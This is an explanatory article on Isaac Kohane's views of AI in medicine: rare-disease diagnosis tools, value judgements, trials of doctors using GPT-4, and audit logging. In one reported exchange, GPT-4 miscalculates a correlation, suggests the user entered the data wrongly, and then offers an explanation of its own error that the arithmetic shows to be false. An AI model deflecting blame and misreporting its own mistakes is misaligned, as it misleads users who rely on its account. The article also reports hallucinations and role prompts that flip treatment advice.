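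Kohane helped develop a specialized program, a neural network called SHEPHERD, with Emily Alsentzer, Michelle Li, Marinka Zitnik and others. It starts from a knowledge graph, a map whose points are genes, diseases, symptoms and biological processes, with lines joining those known to be related. The network gives each point coordinates so that related points are near one another. It places a patient on the map by combining the coordinates of the patient's symptoms, giving more weight to the informative symptoms. It then ranks candidate genes by how close they are to the patient.

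Most rare diseases have too few patients to train a model in the usual way, so the team generated artificial ones. They started with the known signs of each disease, removed some, made others vaguer and added misleading symptoms and genes. They then tested SHEPHERD on 465 of the network's real patients, and it ranked the correct gene between third and fourth on average. Because SHEPHERD uses connections between genes, it can rank a gene highly even if nobody has yet tied it to the patient's disease, as long as its neighbors on the map fit. This lets it avoid part of the limit Kohane described for language models. But it needs a list of symptoms and candidate genes, so its results are not comparable with those of a model that reads a referral letter.

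By 2026, language models had closed at least some of the gap with Exomiser. The models Reese and colleagues tested date from 2023 to early 2025. Nguyen and colleagues report that RareSeek, a specially trained model connected to a knowledge graph, ranked the right disease first in 41.4 percent of cases from the same collection, above Exomiser's 35.5 percent. The two tests may not have used identical cases.

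Chen and colleagues also report that RaDaR beat Exomiser on the Reese cases, ranking the right disease in its top five answers 48.2 percent of the time. But in the original study, Exomiser ranked it in the top three in 46.3 percent of cases and in the top ten in 58.5 percent, so its top-five figure could be higher or lower than RaDaR's. The two teams also scored answers differently. None of these comparisons tests a new general model against Exomiser with genetic data on the same patients.

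The choice between language models and conventional software may matter less than a head-to-head comparison suggests, because the two can be used together. Nguyen and colleagues found that models with extra training, a literature search or other tools ranked the right disease first in 52.5 percent of cases, against 35.4 percent for models working alone. They rated all of these results at high risk of bias, usually because the models might have seen the test cases in training. The *NEJM AI* study likewise applied a model to variants that conventional software had already filtered.

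### "Partial credit"

In December 2023, Kohane predicted that people with undiagnosed rare diseases would increasingly use language models within the year. He thought hospitals would take at least two or three years to adopt them for difficult diagnoses because of slow decision-making and worries about liability. The host of Few & Far Between returned to the subject in *Episode 69* (2026), recorded in February and released on March 17. He summed up the prediction as "the end of the diagnostic odyssey," a stronger phrase than Kohane had used, and asked whether AI had shortened the time to a diagnosis.

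Kohane gave himself "partial credit." He said American patients had not waited for permission, and there were now thousands of stories of people who had used AI to look for a diagnosis. He withheld full credit because the models were still imperfect and worked best for people who knew what they were doing. He said the successes were hard to track because they happened on the patients' side and doctors had little incentive to write them up.

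His prediction about use seems to have come true, but thousands of stories cannot show that the typical search for a diagnosis has become shorter. People misled by a model have less reason to tell their story, and nobody knows how many people have tried using one. Nguyen and colleagues found no study that had measured time to diagnosis in real care.

The nearest estimate comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran RaDaR on the old records of 113 patients, visit by visit. In 61 percent of cases, RaDaR listed the right disease before the doctors first suspected it. The average potential saving was 1.9 months, out of a total delay of 46 months. About 40 of those months had passed before the patients reached the hospitals in the study. Earlier use by patients or their local doctors might save more time, but Kohane finds that use the hardest to track.

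## Where Kohane says the models could mislead, and the safeguards

Some of a language model's errors are hard to notice because they look reasonable. Kohane once gave GPT-4 ten days of a patient's salt intake and blood pressure and asked whether the salt had raised the pressure. GPT-4 replied, correctly, that two things can rise together without one causing the other. He then asked for the correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of measurements follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line. GPT-4 answered 0.88, but the true value is 0.97.

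When Kohane asked why his own figure was different, GPT-4 suggested that he had entered the data wrongly, rounded differently or used another formula, such as Spearman's rank correlation. After he pasted in the output of a statistics program, GPT-4 admitted the error and said it had forgotten to square one of the terms. Lee and colleagues, who published the exchange, suspect that it may have made up this explanation.

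The numbers support that suspicion. The formula divides by a quantity built from squared distances from the average. With these data, leaving out a square would shrink that quantity or barely change it, so the answer would have been 0.97 or higher. The earlier suggestion about Spearman's formula was wrong too. That formula uses only rank order, and since salt and pressure both rose every day, it would have given exactly 1.

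The mistake did little harm, because 0.88 and 0.97 both indicate a strong relationship. For the same reason, only someone who had done the calculation would have caught it. A doctor who has never seen a disease would find it much harder to check a model's output about it.

By 2025, Kohane was less worried about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. In Lee's Microsoft Research podcast series, *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he said that they were becoming rarer and that doctors mostly used the models to jog their memories, then judged the answers for themselves. But Lee said that the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, hallucinated more often than simpler ones.

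### Advice from somewhere else

Kohane worried about the secrecy around GPT-4's training data. If much of the medical text came from Southeast Asia, he said at the Countway Library, the model's advice might not fit the way doctors practice in Boston. He had seen a similar problem in 2020 with models that predicted which Covid patients would die. Their performance was totally different in hospitals a few hundred miles apart because the patients were different.

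The definition of a disease can vary by country. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), which Kohane co-wrote for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives the thresholds for growth hormone deficiency. Doctors stimulate the body to release the hormone and measure the peak. In the United States, a peak above 10 is normal, while many other countries set the threshold at 7. A boy with a peak of 8 is low by the American standard and normal by the other, and a model trained on text that uses both standards could give either answer.

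On The Cognitive Revolution, Kohane suggested connecting the model to a database of a hospital's own patients and practices. This would help with common conditions. But the model might also learn the hospital's bad practices, and the database would contain nothing on a disease the hospital had never seen.

### Who is asking

Kohane observes that people who know more get more out of a model, which matters most for patients and non-specialists. A story he told to make a different point illustrates this. While Kohane was working on the book, his former student Atul Butte, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, was told he had a rare tumor. Butte's wife, a biologist, sent Kohane the diagnosis and the tumor's mutations, and Kohane asked GPT-4 for the right treatment. GPT-4 responded with a question about whether the diagnosis was correct, because those mutations were not typical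 of that tumor. Butte had been misdiagnosed, and his doctors changed the treatment.

Kohane told this story in the final episode of the Microsoft Research series as evidence that cancer patients should have their tumor's genetics checked against a model. But GPT-4 could cast doubt on the diagnosis only because two scientists knew that the mutations mattered and had obtained the data on them. Most families would have typed in only the name of the tumor. Expertise isn't always necessary, since the mother who found her child's tethered cord syndrome had no such training, but she had a neurosurgeon to confirm the answer.

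This warning is in tension with Kohane's claim that GPT-4 could bring the weaker half of doctors much closer to the better half. If better questions get better answers, the best doctors might gain the most. Kohane's solution is a program that listens to the whole appointment and reads the record, so the doctor doesn't have to know what to ask. It would still miss a symptom that nobody mentioned.

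### The wedding and the growth hormone

Even a model with accurate facts can give the wrong advice if it has no information about what the patient wants. Kohane gives the example of a cancer patient with a wedding to attend in six months, who might choose a better chance of being well at the wedding over a better chance of living another year.

Suppose a mild treatment gives this patient a 90 percent chance of being well at the wedding and a 30 percent chance of the extra year, while a harsh treatment gives a 50 percent chance of each (the percentages are invented). If the extra year is worth 1 to the patient and being well at the wedding is worth *w*, the mild treatment is worth 0.9*w* + 0.3 and the harsh one 0.5*w* + 0.5, so the mild one is better whenever *w* is above 0.5. A model could estimate all four percentages perfectly and still recommend the wrong treatment, because *w* depends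 on the patient's preferences rather than on medical facts.

Yu and colleagues point out that doctors have studied this problem since the 1950s as decision analysis, which separates the chance of each outcome from its value to the person affected. One way to measure that value is the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living for some years in poor health and a gamble that brings the same number of years in good health with probability *p* and death otherwise. The interviewer varies *p* until the person has no preference, and that *p* is the value of the poorer health. Doing this with each patient takes time, so researchers often use survey averages, which may not match what a particular patient wants.

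The article's main example is a 14-year-old boy who is short but not unusually so, taller than about a tenth of boys his age. His hormone peak is 8, and doctors can't find a cause for his short height. Two years of daily injections might add two centimeters or nothing. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same description of him each time, but told it to answer as the treating physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents.

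GPT-4 recommended the hormone when told to act as the physician and recommended against it when told to act as the insurer. Kohane said on the podcast that the insurer's version gave the better scientific reasons and that he tended to agree with it. But it bothered him that an instruction about whom to speak for had reversed the decision, and that a company could build such an instruction into a product, where the patient might never see it.

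This is one borderline case, chosen because reasonable people disagree about it. The article contrasts it with an eight-year-old who makes almost no growth hormone because of a known mutation. Treating that child is uncontroversial, so a change of role might matter much less. Values also influence naming a disease less than choosing a treatment, but they do affect the search for a diagnosis, for example when someone must decide whether sequencing a patient's genome is worth the money.

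Values can also get into a model before anyone types a question. After the first round of training, people rank sample answers, and developers use the rankings to adjust the model. About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. The problem isn't unique to AI. Until 2021, guidelines recommended a standard formula for kidney function that took into account whether the patient was Black. This made the estimates more accurate by one measure, but critics said it could delay transplants.

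In 2024, Kohane tried to measure how closely models' priorities for patients matched his own. He chose who should come first in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients and gave GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude the same choices. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), all three did well on the easy pairs but matched his choices much less often on the hard ones, especially when both patients were acutely ill. GPT-4 sometimes gave a different answer when asked again. Giving the models examples of Kohane's decisions made GPT-4 more consistent and Claude less consistent. Because the standard was one doctor's choices, a mismatch may only mean that another doctor would have chosen differently too. Kohane's Human Values Project is meant to repeat such comparisons in varied settings, including rural India and cities in China and the United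 States.

### Insurers, hospitals and patients

In 2023, Kohane expected insurers, hospitals and patients each to have an AI aligned with their own interests. He hoped the public would support the patients' version most, and said he would be far more willing to give his data to a system that worked on his behalf.

Kohane was more worried in his later comments. Lee described seeing a dermatologist about a growth on his cheek. A human scribe then wrote that the growth had kept him from wearing a Covid mask safely. Nobody had said this during the visit, but the claim justified full payment. Lee thought an AI scribe would not have added it. Kohane agreed that the models were more impartial for now, but most hospitals were losing money, and he expected them to want AI that helped with such billing. He asked what would happen when a model correctly classified a profitable MRI scan as unnecessary.

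Insurers have the opposite incentive. Kohane told Harvard Magazine that approving 3 percent fewer requests across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars. Patients had already sued UnitedHealthcare in 2023, accusing it of using a flawed algorithm to deny claims.

Kohane hoped that, in the years after 2025, patients would have an agent that acts only for them and shows them the best treatment regardless of cost. He admitted that this treatment might "break your bank," and left politicians and health officials to decide whether to pay for it.

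### Why not just test it?

In his book, Kohane rejects the idea of approving a model through a trial, as medicine does with drugs, or through exams, as it does with trainees. A trial works for a program that detects eye disease in photographs, because researchers can define the patients and the right answer in advance. GPT-4 covers too much and changes too often for such a trial.

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kohane for The Cognitive Revolution, was not convinced. He suggested giving GPT-4 to one population but not another, then comparing how many people in each were alive and well after a few years. He had in mind an old RAND study that compared people given free healthcare with people who did not get it.

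Kohane replied that patients and doctors in the group without GPT-4 would hear about it and use it anyway. He added that if one health system did better than another, the cause might be GPT-4 or any of the other differences between them. He thought the result of the comparison would be good for little more than "cocktail party conversation."

His objections are practical, and researchers can partly answer them. If they assigned many clinics at random, other differences between the groups would tend to even out. Unofficial use of the models would make the two groups more alike, which would usually hide a benefit, so a clear improvement would still be informative. Kohane himself expected people to run such trials, with thousands or hundreds of thousands of patients.

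The models' constant change is harder to deal with. Avancini and Longui (2026), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature*, asked ChatGPT the same 36 questions at the start of the study, after three months and after a year. Its scores improved after an update from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so the first results were out of date. The results depended even more on the definition of a good answer. On a scale from 0 to 6 for agreement with specialists, 96.9 percent of the answers scored at least 3, but only 46.3 percent scored 5 or 6. ChatGPT was less accurate on the more specialized questions about diagnosis and treatment.

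Medical licensing exams have a different weakness. They don't test whether a candidate has common sense or cares if the patient lives, because examiners take both for granted in a human. Examiners can't assume either in a model, which could pass every exam and still fail to ask about the wedding.

Kohane thought GPT-4 was not ready to be a torchbearer, so he saw its role as a partner. He described a tireless, up-to-date assistant that is "sometimes wrong," with a doctor there to judge its answers. Keeping a human in the loop was his main safeguard in 2023, and he guaranteed "lots of problems" without it.

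### Does the human in the loop help?

A 2024 study tested this partnership on 50 American physicians in general specialties. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 with their usual references and the other half to use only the references. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

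| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual references | 73.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92.1% |

After statistical adjustment, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than those without it, though the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 7.6. GPT-4 alone scored 15.5 points higher than the physicians without it. That part of the study was small, with only three runs through the same six cases, and the researchers had written GPT-4's instructions carefully while the physicians received no training. The scoring may also have favored a program that can list evidence at length. Still, the physicians improved little with access to a tool that gave better answers on its own.

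Kohane discussed a result like this in the Microsoft Research finale. He blamed the effort of giving the model the right context, which interrupts a doctor's own thinking, and compared the doctor to a new cyclist who suddenly notices that he is balancing and falls off. That may be part of the explanation, but the physicians may also have seen correct suggestions and preferred their own ideas. Doctors can benefit from a model under some conditions, since the randomized rare-disease trial of 2026 found a large gain in correct diagnoses.

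Safe use also requires doctors to reject a model's bad answers, though. The 2024 study provides little evidence on whether they do, because GPT-4's answers were mostly good. The 2026 trial gives some reason for concern, since physicians who used the model were more often confident when they were wrong, but it did not test whether physicians would catch deliberately planted errors.

Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford physician, noticed that a patient's after-visit instructions gave the wrong dose of Tylenol, and ChatGPT also found the error when she asked it to check. But she already knew the right dose, and doctors usually lack that kind of knowledge about an obscure genetic disease.

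Checking also takes time. Kohane said on the Microsoft Research podcast that when doctors properly reviewed the letters GPT-4 drafted to patients, it was not clear that they saved any time. He suspected that doctors in trials of AI note-taking were unusually careful because they knew researchers were watching, and that they would check the output much less once no one was. If he is right, trials overestimate how well human review works in an ordinary clinic.

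In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji discusses a *JAMA* commentary in which Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors can, whether or not the doctors use AI. Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which has traditionally measured how care is organized and delivered as well as how patients fare. The 2024 study can't settle the question because its cases came with the relevant facts already collected, and a model working alone in a clinic would have to collect them.

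Kohane has moved partly in the same direction. In 2023, he wanted a human in the loop until the models looked "quite different." By 2025, he said that lucky patients would have a doctor with AI to coordinate their care, but that most people would realistically have an AI do it because medicine was running out of doctors. The AI would have to earn its certificate through "trial by fire," like a young doctor starting in a clinic. This is close to the trainee role he had rejected, except that the AI would qualify through supervised practice instead of an exam.

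### "Compared with what?"

Kohane weighs all these warnings against the care that patients actually get. He made that comparison the theme of *Compared with What?*, an October 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and applied it even to bias on the podcast. He said he can't measure or change a prejudice shared by 100,000 doctors, but he can cheaply measure a model's bias and correct at least some of it.

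The argument is fair, but it requires a good measurement of today's care, which many studies lack. In the blog post *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the physician allenlimd examines a study led by Brodeur that compared AI with doctors. In five of the study's six experiments, the doctors' results came from earlier work, some published in 2021, rather than from doctors tested alongside the model. The physician also argues that the model's advantage in the emergency room was greatest at the start, when little was known about the patient, and shrank as information came in. Kohane said in 2025 that he would be surprised if AI had yet produced measurable gains in quality across a whole health system.

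Kohane makes one exception to the comparison with existing care, for systematic errors that nobody knows about. His example is a model that sets a drug's dose 20 percent too high, so that complications rise from 1 percent of patients to 5 percent. A doctor who treats 20 such patients would expect about one complication and could easily put it down to bad luck. Among 10,000 patients, there would be 500 complications instead of 100.

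To catch such errors, Kohane has proposed MedLog, a record of every decision in which AI was used, including the exact version of the model and the information it was given. He compares it to the black box in an aircraft. If a patient died, investigators could look up what information the model had been given, and hospitals could notice when the model's advice began to drift. A log would work best for common drugs and conditions. For a disease with 70 known patients, hospitals would have to pool their records across countries and add the final diagnosis, which may come years after the model's advice.
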